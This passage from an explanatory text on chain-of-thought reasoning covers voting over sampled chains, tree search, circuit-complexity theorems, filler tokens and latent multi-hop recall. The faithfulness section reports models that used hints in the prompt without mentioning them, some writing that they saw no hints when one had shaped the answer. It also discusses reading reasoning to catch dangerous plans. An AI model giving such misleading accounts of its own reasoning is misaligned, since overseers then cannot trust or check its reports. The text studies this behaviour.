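An answer can have the highest total probability across all chains even if greedy decoding follows a chain that ends in a different answer. There are too many possible chains to compute this total exactly, but it can be estimated as the fraction of sampled chains that end in that answer. Self-consistency picks the answer that appears most often in the sample.

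In one of the paper's examples, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip. He stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled chain subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25.

If 14 of 40 chains end in 25, 9 end in 40, 7 end in 45, and the other 10 are split among answers with at most three votes each, the vote returns 25. This is the correct answer, although only 35% of the chains reached it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example of a model that is right only 30% of the time, where the correct answer can still win if the wrong ones are spread out. Wang and colleagues expected this to be the usual pattern, since different sound arguments reach the same answer,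 while mistaken ones are less likely to agree.

On GSM8K, voting raised the largest PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%, Codex from 60.1% to 78.0% and LaMDA from 17.1% to 27.7%. PaLM gained 12 points on AQuA but less than 2 on CommonsenseQA. Voting also works with a trigger phrase. With "Let's think step by step", it raised PaLM's GSM8K score from 43.0% to 69.2%, above its score with eight demonstrations and a single chain. On some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was less accurate with a single chain of thought than when it answered directly, but voting made it more accurate than direct answers.

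With 40 chains, the model has to write about 40 times as much as with one, but Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 chains gave most of the benefit. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so it can't directly choose among essays.

Several comparisons suggest that the vote works because the reasoning varies. When the team instead put the demonstrations in 40 different orders and took one greedy answer from each, LaMDA scored only 19.2% on GSM8K, against 27.7% with 40 sampled chains. Giving more weight to chains to which PaLM assigned higher probabilities did not help either. With probabilities adjusted for length, the weighted vote scored 74.1% and the plain vote 74.4%. PaLM gave its correct and incorrect solutions similar probabilities, so the probabilities did little to distinguish them. Agreement was a better guide, since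 answers shared by more chains were more often correct.

### When the most common answer is wrong

As with the votes on single moves in the Towers of Hanoi, a vote over whole chains helps only if the most common answer is correct. Suppose each chain has a 0.6 probability of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. A vote of three chains is correct when at least two of them are, which has a probability of 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. With 41 chains, the probability rises to about 0.9. If each chain has a 0.4 probability of being correct instead, adding chains makes the vote less accurate, and the probability of a correct result falls from 0.352 with three chains to about 0.1 with 41.

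For this reason, accuracy can't rise with the number of chains on every question, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* claims it always does. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, using 64 chains per question. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. In the worst cases, the chance fell by over 45 percentage points.

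Average accuracy nevertheless rose slightly with voting, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, though far less than on GSM8K. A few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points, and many of the questions where accuracy fell were probably ones the model rarely got right anyway. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) also found that voting helped on easy questions but made no difference or did harm on hard ones.

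Agreement was also a much worse sign of correctness here than Wang and colleagues found on GSM8K. On the questions where its chains agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where its chains agreed least. Bahuguna tried voting only when the first few chains disagreed, but this was no more accurate than always voting. Why agreement is such a poor sign of correctness on these questions remains unexplained. Both models are small, and Llama did little better than guessing, so the results may not hold for stronger models.

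Another check, such as further reasoning or a program that tests the answer, could instead overrule the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separates the cases where this corrects a wrong answer ("rescues") from those where it replaces a right one with a wrong one ("regressions"). The change in accuracy reflects only the number of rescues minus the number of regressions. In tests with three reasoning models on competition mathematics, settings with similar gains in accuracy produced different numbers of regressions.

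### Tree of thoughts: searching over partial chains

Self-consistency compares chains only once they are finished, so a chain that goes wrong in its first line still runs to the end. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge partial chains and continued only the most promising ones. Their main test was the Game of 24, in which a player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 give (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 proposed possible first steps, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then judged three times whether each resulting position could reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". A program kept the five best positions and repeated the process until only one number was left. This method solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, compared with 4% for a single chain of thought and 9% for a vote over 100 chains. About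 60% of the single chains made the game unwinnable with their first step.

The search cost $0.74 per game, while writing 100 separate chains cost $0.47. At least one of those 100 chains was correct in 49% of the games, so even choosing perfectly among them would have solved fewer games than the search. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), the search visited about 70 positions per game and called the model four times per position.

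The Game of 24 suits this method unusually well, because its steps are short and hopeless positions are often easy to recognise. On 100 problems from GSM8K, a simpler version of the search raised GPT-4's score only from 86% to 90%. The search also depends on the model proposing good steps. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, solved 19% of the games when it both proposed and judged the steps. This rose to 31% when GPT-4 did the judging, and to 64% when GPT-4 instead did the proposing.

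## Why written steps raise accuracy

Written steps often raise accuracy, but most of the results so far don't explain why. There are three main explanations. Written steps may give a model more sequential computation, since each token takes another forward pass. They may divide a hard problem into steps that are each easy enough to get right. The words themselves may help, by bringing relevant facts into the text or by setting a careful style. All three explanations could be true, but they predict different results when researchers move the reasoning after the answer or put mistakes in it.

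### More sequential computation

Suppose a prompt describes five cups in a row, labelled A to E, and gives instructions for rearranging them: swap the first two cups, then move the last cup to the front, then swap the first and third. A model that writes down the row after each instruction gets BACDE, then EBACD, then ABECD. Each row depends only on the previous row and one instruction, so a longer list of instructions only adds more rows.

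A model that must answer at once has to use its layers to work out the combined effect of all the instructions. It could do some of this in parallel by merging neighbouring instructions into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on. A thousand instructions would take ten rounds. But longer lists still need more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, describes this limit with circuits, or networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path through it, and therefore the number of operations that have to happen one after another. Two classes of problems matter here:

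- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The number of gates may grow as a polynomial of the input length, and some gates can take a majority vote over many inputs.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as the rounds of merging do. Each gate takes at most two inputs.

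Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and theorists widely believe that NC¹ is larger. One of the hardest problems in NC¹ is deciding whether a list of rearrangements returns five cups to their original order. If NC¹ is larger, this problem is outside TC⁰.

It has been proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers without writing intermediate steps. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this result to evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. Both tasks use arithmetic modulo a prime number, so that a fixed set of tokens covers every value.

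The theorem by Feng and colleagues assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. For any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on the network's width, there is a problem length at which no transformer within those limits can solve every problem directly. With written steps, a transformer of constant size can solve problems of every length. Five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations, and the steps are the ones a student would write, such as simplifying one operation at a time. Feng and colleagues explain that the model's output is fed back as input, so its "effective depth" grows with the length of the solution.

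In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a given number of written steps adds to what a transformer can compute. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Adding a list of numbers modulo 7 |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory (the class L) | No known problem where so few steps help |
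| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and possibly more | Tracking the five cups |
| About n² | Includes some problems that need a search | Finding whether one-way roads connect two towns |
| Any polynomial of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P) | Solving linear equations |

Their general result, for t(n) written steps, is

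TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

The left side means a transformer can do in t(n) written steps anything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do in about t(n) steps. The right side means the transformer can't solve problems that need much more memory than the text it writes. The left side requires some idealisations. For example, each part of the network that looks back at earlier tokens must give equal weight to the tokens it selects and none to the rest.

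*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar result for networks that store every number with a constant number of bits, which is closer to real hardware. Without written steps, such a network can't tell whether a long string of digits contains an even number of 1s. With T written steps, it can reproduce any circuit with T gates by writing the value of one gate at each step. A row of dots would add forward passes but carry no values from one to the next. The proof allows a different network for each input length, which is a weaker result than showing that one network works for all lengths.

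Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on these problems. Without written steps, the models mostly scored about 20% on rearrangements of five items, the same as guessing one of five. Models with written steps solved the task well. Since those models also saw more information in training, the researchers trained a third group to predict the intermediate results without being able to write them down and read them back. As the theory predicts, this group still failed on rearrangements but did well on adding numbers modulo 7 for lists of reasonable length, a task that doesn't have to be done in order.

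The theorems do not show that a trained model will learn these procedures. The proofs construct the weights by hand, and training may never find them. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their results on what transformers can do "do not directly imply transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively". The experiments give some evidence that models can learn the procedures, but the researchers supplied correct steps during training, which someone prompting an existing model cannot do. A 2026 overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, still describes the larger classes as believed, but not proved, to be more powerful than TC⁰.

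The theorems also concern what happens as problems get longer, but don't identify the length at which a particular model fails. If each layer could do one round of merging, the 96 layers of the largest GPT-3 would be enough for lists far longer than any prompt. Two halvings should fit easily, yet GPT-3 got the juggler problem wrong when it had to answer at once. A lack of layers therefore probably doesn't explain that mistake, or most failures on GSM8K, whose problems are also short. More likely, the model never learned to use its layers for such calculations, although it had learned to do each step separately.

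### Easier steps

If a problem takes n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the answer, then the model succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 90% reliability per step, it solves a five-step problem 59% of the time and a twenty-step problem 12% of the time. At 99%, the figures are 95% and 82%. A small improvement in each step therefore makes a large difference to a long solution.

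If a model gets each step right with probability p, written steps help when pⁿ, its chance of getting all n steps right, is higher than its chance of answering correctly without them. A model whose steps are only 60% reliable would solve about 8% of five-step problems, which may be no better than answering directly. This could be why chain-of-thought prompting did little for the small models of 2022, or even made them less accurate.

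The results from Wei and colleagues allow a rough check of the formula. The table below uses each model's accuracy on one-step problems as p and gives the expected scores for two-step and eight-step problems, the shortest and longest in GSM8K.

| Model | One-step problems (p) | Formula, two steps | Formula, eight steps | Actual GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 94.1% | 89% | 61% | 56.9% |
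| Codex | 91.8% | 84% | 50% | 63.1% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 88.8% | 79% | 39% | 46.9% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 85.6% | 73% | 29% | 29.9% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 76.2% | 58% | 11% | 14.3% |

The actual scores are all closer to the eight-step prediction than to the two-step prediction, although GSM8K includes many shorter problems. A model therefore seems less reliable on a step within a longer problem than on a one-step problem. This makes sense, because in a longer problem the model must also decide which step comes next.

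In a more direct test, Wei and colleagues made some of the steps more reliable by having a calculator redo the arithmetic. This raised UL2's accuracy from 19.1% to 42.7% on MAWPS, a collection of mostly short word problems, but only from 4.4% to 6.9% on GSM8K. Arithmetic was the model's weak point on the short problems, while on GSM8K's longer ones the model usually didn't find the right calculation.

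The formula also assumes that mistakes are never corrected. If a model corrects a share r of its mistakes before moving to the next step, each step succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)r. When steps are 90% reliable and the model corrects half of its mistakes, the chance of getting five steps right rises from 59% to 77%. If it corrects nine in ten, each step becomes 99% reliable and the chance rises to 95%.

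Checking can also do harm, because a model may "correct" a step that was right. Correct steps are much more common than wrong ones, so even a low rate of false alarms can cancel out the repairs. In the example where the model repairs half of its mistakes, the benefit disappears if it spoils one in every 18 correct steps. Real mistakes are not independent. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier wrong answers made later ones more likely, so repairing a mistake early may help more than the formula suggests.

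One explanation for why small steps are easier is that written text often connects closely related facts but less often states what follows from several of them together. A genealogy might record that Dambar Shah was the father of Krishna Shah, and that Krishna Shah was the father of Rudra Shah, without stating that Rudra was Dambar's grandchild. A model trained on it would learn both links but would have no practice in going directly from Dambar to Rudra. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes a related theory by Prystawski, Li and Goodman, in which a chain of thought moves through a network of related ideas from the question to the answer. It also cites evidence that models explore such networks poorly, tending to follow one path without considering others.

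### What the words contribute

In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a table tennis session and 25% more in the second half. LaMDA wrote in words that he scored 4 × 1.25 = 5 points in the second half, and so 9 in total. When the demonstrations contained only equations, it wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which confuses minutes with points, and answered 6. (The muddled equation happens to equal 9.)

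The researchers tested this on whole benchmarks. They also tried putting the reasoning after the answer, to find out whether it helps only by reminding the model of relevant knowledge. The table gives the accuracy of LaMDA with 137 billion parameters. Most problems in SVAMP and MAWPS need few steps.

| What the demonstrations contain | GSM8K | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 43.2% |
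| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 35.1% | 50.1% |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1% | 30.7% | 43.6% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3% | 36.7% | 57.9% |

Writing only equations helped with short problems but not with GSM8K, where turning a whole story into one equation is hard. Reasoning in words let the model translate the story one piece at a time, which supports the idea that written reasoning works by making the steps easier.

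Reasoning placed after the answer had almost no benefit. If the demonstrations worked only by making the model more careful or reminding it of arithmetic, they should have helped whether the reasoning came before or after the answer. The test doesn't rule out that the model's own words help it recall knowledge, though, because words written after an answer can't affect it.

*Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) gives examples in which the model's words seem to supply missing facts. Asked how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds have, PaLM wrote that dogs and cats have four legs each and birds have two, and correctly answered 48. When the demonstrations contained only equations, it added 5 + 2 + 10 and answered 17. In another case, it converted "Christmas Eve of 1937" to 12/24/1937 before working out the date a week earlier.

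Such facts come from the model's training, so it may not matter whether the demonstrations reason correctly. To test this, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) wrote demonstrations with nonsensical reasoning for *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct chain adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The faulty chain subtracts 32 from 42 to get the sister's 10 extra chocolates, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

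Both teams also changed other features of the demonstrations. The table gives their results on GSM8K. Wang, Min and colleagues used the instruction-tuned GPT-3 model text-davinci-002, and Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh used PaLM with 62 billion parameters.

| Model | Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Answers only | 15.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | Correct reasoning | 48.5% |
| text-davinci-002 | Invalid reasoning | 39.5% |
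| text-davinci-002 | Correct reasoning with its parts in random order | 23.1% |
| text-davinci-002 | Reasoning with numbers and wording unrelated to the question | 11.0% |
| PaLM | Answers only | 10.1% |
| PaLM | Correct reasoning | 27.4% |
| PaLM | Greek letters in place of numbers | 25.7% |
| PaLM | Wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4% |
| PaLM | Words without the equations | 21.5% |
| PaLM | People and objects that differ from those in the question | 16.6% |
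| PaLM | Equations without the words | 10.0% |

Demonstrations with invalid reasoning produced nearly three-quarters of the accuracy gain that correct ones did. The model did not imitate the errors, and when it reached the right answer, its own steps were almost always sound. Of the 196 problems it solved with only one of the two prompts, it solved 62 with the invalid demonstrations. Wang, Min and colleagues concluded that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining, and that the demonstrations mainly showed it what form to use. The important features of the demonstrations were that their reasoning used the numbers and objects in the question and took the steps in order.

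This agrees with the earlier evidence that demonstrations often help a model locate a task it already knows. But the content of the demonstrations can matter a lot when the answer depends on a particular relation between facts. When judging whether sentences about sports were plausible, PaLM scored 93.7% with demonstrations that contained correct reasoning, 71.1% with demonstrations that gave only answers, and 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing, with demonstrations that linked activities to the wrong sports. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that the false facts may have led the model to actively produce wrong answers.

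### Changing the model's own reasoning

Altering the demonstrations changes what a model reads before it starts writing. To test whether the model uses the reasoning it writes itself, researchers let it write a chain of thought, change that chain, and ask for the answer again.

The simplest change to a chain of thought is to cut it short. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes a test that stops the chain after each sentence and asks the model to answer from what is there. If the answer stays the same from the second sentence on, the later sentences are probably post-hoc reasoning, which justifies a conclusion the model had already reached. Reasoning that appears before the answer can still be post-hoc, because the model may have reached its answer internally before it started writing.

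*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) makes stronger changes to the reasoning in 50 correct responses for each model and dataset, either replacing it with three dots or adding a mistake that points to the opposite answer. If the model still gives its original answer, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. The study often found post-hoc reasoning on the tasks it examined.

Corrupting one step at a time can reveal which parts of a chain matter. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), corrupting a randomly chosen step lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on average, and corrupting a step next to the one where the model seemed to commit to its answer lowered it by 2.0. Corrupting the commitment step itself changed accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Many of the other corrupted steps came after the model had committed, which may explain the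 small effects.

These small effects may be weaker evidence than they seem that much of the text is unnecessary, because a model that reads a finished chain may copy the answer stated at the end. Suppose a chain correctly adds 12 and 30, and a researcher changes the 30 to 20 but leaves the last line, "The answer is 42". The model will probably answer 42. The corrupted step then looks useless, although the model may have needed the original step to work out 42. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) makes this argument and notes that a model could use its steps to compute the answer while writing them, yet rely on the stated answer when reading them back.

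*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts a step in a chain of thought and removes everything after it. It does this on logic and arithmetic problems, with up to five corrupted versions of each chain, and looks for the step where a corruption most influences the answer.

Even then, an unchanged answer could mean either that the model ignored the corrupted step or that it noticed the mistake and repaired it, which would mean it was reading its reasoning closely. This ambiguity is worse with reasoning models, since they often go back over their work. It also affects tests such as the one in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), where a second model, told to act as "an evil mathematician", writes a plausible but wrong next step. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to read what the model writes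 next as well as score its answer.

### Whether the text shows how the model reached its answer

Written reasoning is called faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. It can raise accuracy without being fully faithful, because the text may leave out something that influenced the model.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues compared models' answers and explanations with and without prompt features that suggested a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the suggestions shifted the answers significantly, but the reasoning never referred to them. A reader would have seen an ordinary argument for the suggested answer, with no sign that the prompt had influenced it.

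In 2025, Anthropic examined the same problem in reasoning models by giving them questions that contained hints about the answer. The models often used a hint without mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* also describes reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" although the hint had demonstrably affected their answers. Training a model to reason at length therefore does not ensure that it writes down everything that influences its answers.

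These experiments show that written reasoning can be incomplete, but not that it is useless. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. For instance, a model might work through a problem properly and use the hint only to choose between two close options. Its written steps would still have contributed to the answer, even though they left out the hint.

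Hints are also particularly easy to leave out of written reasoning, because following one takes so little computation that a model can do it in a single forward pass. But if a task needs more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform in one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results to use them. Reasoning that a task requires should therefore be harder to hide than a preference for a suggested answer. This matters for catching dangerous plans by reading a model's reasoning, since complicated plans may need written steps.

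The argument follows from the theorems about sequential computation and has similar limits. Under the argument, the text must carry the information, but people may not be able to understand it. The argument also doesn't apply to tasks that a model can do without written steps, and the theorems don't identify which tasks those are for a particular model.

### When written reasoning makes models worse

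In logic tests by Tong and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute, written reasoning helped on broad, shallow problems and hurt on narrow, deep ones. This is unexpected if written steps help by adding sequential computation, because they should then help most with problems that need long chains of steps. The researchers' dataset, PITA, contains over 23 million statements, each with a Lean proof that it is true or false. Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

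Researchers fine-tuned two versions of each of several open models, one to write the proof and then the verdict, and the other to give only the verdict. Both versions trained only on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median. Depth here means the number of steps in a proof, and breadth means the number of different statements of a given size.

On the two broad sets of statements, writing proofs especially helped larger models. The deepest set consisted of variations on the pigeonhole principle, the fact that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two. Their proofs can be extremely long. On this set, 7-billion-parameter models that answered directly beat those that wrote proofs by as much as 50 percentage points.

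The errors help to explain this. The models that wrote proofs generally made fewer wrong judgements, but on deep problems they often failed to finish the proof and so gave no verdict. A model that answers directly avoids this risk and doesn't have to follow the proof at all. It may be able to learn a shortcut that works well enough on a narrow set of similar statements, but in a broad set such shortcuts tend to fail on new statements.

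To study the trade-off in a simpler setting, Tong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to decide whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. As they added more separate chains, the models that answered directly got worse at longer distances, while the models that first listed the symbols in a chain did not. When the chains were made longer, the direct models had the advantage. Doubling the network's width let the direct models handle chains about twice as long, but let the models that wrote out their steps handle chains only about 1.4 times as long. In a November 2026 summary, the researchers suggest that long reasoning dilutes the information needed for the right answer.

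This doesn't contradict the theorems, which show only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find those weights, and a model may fail to keep track of a long text. But the finding does limit how far the results extend to everyday use. PITA's models learned from ready-made formal proofs, while current reasoning models develop their own ways of reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. PITA's models also sometimes reached a correct verdict without a valid proof, so accuracy was an imperfect guide to the quality of the reasoning, even where a computer could check every line.

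## What models compute without writing steps

A model that has to answer immediately can still use all its layers, but it can compute more if it first gets extra tokens, even ones with no useful content, called filler tokens. These are usually dots or a count such as "1 2 3", placed between the question and the answer. If filler tokens raise accuracy, some of the benefit of written reasoning may come from its length rather than its content.

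At each token, every layer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. The next layer can also use the hidden states at earlier tokens. A hundred dots after a question therefore give the model a hundred more places to compute, and its computation at the token just before the answer can use the results from all of them.

Filler dots can't lengthen the chain of computation, though. A result moves up a layer each time the model uses it at a later token, so in a model with 96 layers it can pass through at most 96, however many dots there are. Written steps avoid this limit by carrying results back to the bottom layer. A dot can't carry a result back because it is the same whatever the model has computed.

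Filler should therefore help most when the work splits into independent parts. To find two numbers in a list of 20 that add up to 100, a model may have to check 190 pairs, and it can use different dots to check different pairs at the same time. Following a long list of cup swaps is harder to divide up, because each arrangement depends on the one before.

### Early tests with padding and dots

EleutherAI padded its direct arithmetic prompts with spaces to test whether GPT-3 benefited from the steps it wrote or just from the extra forward passes. On the simplest expressions, accuracy was 13.90% with the spaces and 15.40% without them. The spaces also lowered accuracy slightly on deeper expressions.

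Wei and colleagues ran a similar test, replacing the reasoning in their demonstrations with as many dots as there were characters in the equation that solved the problem. The model did about as well as when the demonstrations gave only answers.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues and Kshitij Sachan separately tested whether filler helped commercial models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. In Sachan's tests, GPT-4 gained about 10 points on GSM8K with filler but showed no clear benefit on most other tasks.

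These results did not show whether the models were unable to use filler or had never learned to. They also did not show whether the benchmarks contained problems where filler would help.

### Training a small model to use dots

Pfau and colleagues designed a problem that suits filler. Given a list of numbers, the model must determine whether any three of them add up to zero when it adds each digit position separately and drops the tens. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers do, because the first digits give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and the second digits give 0 + 3 + 7 = 10, and both become 0. A list of twelve numbers contains 220 sets of three.

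A model can split this work across the dots. At each dot it adds up one pair, and in the next layer it checks whether the list contains a third number that cancels the sum. At the final token it checks whether there was a match at any dot. The many additions happen in parallel, so the computation needs only a few layers.

The team trained small Llama models with four layers and 34 million parameters on 10 million examples. The models easily learned to handle lists of six numbers with or without dots. With twelve numbers, models using dots scored 100%, while those without dots scored 66%, close to guessing on this task, despite training for five times as many steps.

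To check whether the model used the dots for relevant computation, Pfau and colleagues retrained only its last attention layer, which reads from earlier tokens, to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with more dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. The retrained layer might have solved the problem itself, so they repeated the test on an easier version that needs no dots. There, 2% of the dots were enough for perfect accuracy.

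Learning to use the dots was difficult. Half of the training examples had to show the sums of the pairs written out, in an order that let each sum be computed independently. Models trained only on examples with dots did no better than models that used no dots. Training on more natural written reasoning, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, also failed to teach the models to use dots. Most explanations that people write have this dependence, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, though they did not rule out that later models would.

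In a second task, the model has to count pairs that add up to zero in a list of disguised numbers. The key to the disguise comes only at the end, so the model first processes the numbers without being able to decode them. Repeating the disguised list, with dots in between, raised accuracy from 78.7% to 93.6%, nearly as high as the 95.1% with written reasoning. A similar method later worked on large models.

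### Filler and repeated questions in large models

In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that many large models benefit from filler without any special training. He used 907 mostly easy competition problems, about two-thirds of them from a contest for American middle-school students. Older collections were unsuitable because Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of their problems without reasoning and did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, which strongly suggests that it had memorised the answers.

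The prompt contained ten solved problems and told the model to reply immediately with only a number. Greenblatt followed the new problem with either nothing, a count from 1 to 300, or four more copies of the problem. For Anthropic's models, he also wrote the first word of the reply, "Answer:", so that the model had to continue with its answer. The table gives the results for some of the models as the percentage of problems solved.

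| Model | Problem once | Count from 1 to 300 added | Problem five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 |

If the filler did nothing, gains as large as those for Opus 4.5 would occur less than once in a million tests. On a separate set of arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, the model's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 58.7% with a count to 100 and to 59.8% with ten copies of the problem. In the full series of arithmetic tests, a count to 1,000 helped less than a count to 100.

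GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3 also showed no clear gain. Greenblatt made dozens of comparisons, so some of the small differences are probably noise. For instance, GPT-5.1 showed a statistically significant drop of 2 points on arithmetic when the problem was repeated. Weaker models that benefited generally gained more from repeated problems than from filler. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, so the effect existed well over a year before this test.

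A different explanation would be that the prompt made Opus 4.5 try harder by announcing that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem". Greenblatt tested this after a reader raised it:

| Change to the prompt for Opus 4.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Filler with the explanation | 51.1% |
| Filler without the explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
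| Explanation but no filler | 45.8% |

So the tokens made the difference, and the wording had almost no effect. The kind of filler also had little effect on Opus 4.5's score, which was 50% with dots and 51% with 300 words of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text.

In other models, the effect of filler depends more on the task and the kind of filler. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-235B on three tasks. Every kind of filler helped it count variables, but none helped with arithmetic expressions. In multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while the names of animals or fruits lowered it to almost zero.

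*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested several open-weight models and found gains from filler only when it came between the question and the answer. This is what the proposed mechanism predicts. The computation at each token can't use later tokens, so filler placed before the question can't be used to process it.

It is less clear what the models do with the extra tokens. Greenblatt first called their use a basic form of "meta-cognition", because a model has to determine what to compute at a token that gives it no guidance, but later agreed that the term needed more caveats. One reader suggested that the model attempts the problem several times in parallel and benefits from the best attempt. Another pointed out that repeating the problem lets the model process the beginning with the end already in context, as in Pfau and colleagues' task with the disguised numbers. That can't be the whole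 explanation, since a sequence of counting numbers worked as well as repetition for the strongest Claude models.

The benefit may also be limited to arithmetic. Many of the competition problems involve a lot of it, and Greenblatt notes that a model could do better on word problems just because its calculations improved. Parallel work can help even with a calculation that looks sequential. If a step depends on a digit the model hasn't worked out yet, different tokens could compute the result for each of the ten possible digits, and a later layer could select the right one.

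Written reasoning is still far more effective. With 12,000 tokens to reason, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems, about 45 points more than when it answered directly, while filler added about 6 points. Greenblatt also expressed the gain as a time horizon, the time a person needs for problems that the model solves half the time. Repeating the problem made this horizon about 1.3 times as long for the models that benefited. Opus 4.5 estimated the times for a typical student who qualifies for a harder American contest.

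### Linking facts from memory

Besides doing arithmetic, a model might combine facts it knows without writing steps. To name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Researchers call this a two-hop question. A model that answers immediately has to find the age in its earlier layers so that later layers can look up the element.

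Many such questions have shortcuts. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may correctly answer "the United States" because it associates the actress with that country, without working out the year.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts to rule out shortcuts and memorised answers. They report that, without writing out intermediate steps, models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could combine an invented fact with one they already knew, but could not combine two invented facts.

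In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt returned to real facts, including Nobel and Oscar winners, atomic numbers and the order in which US states joined the union. He chose questions for which always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

| Model | Filler | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 46% | 18% |
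| Gemini 3 Pro | Count to 300 | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | None | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Count to 300 | 31% | 7% |

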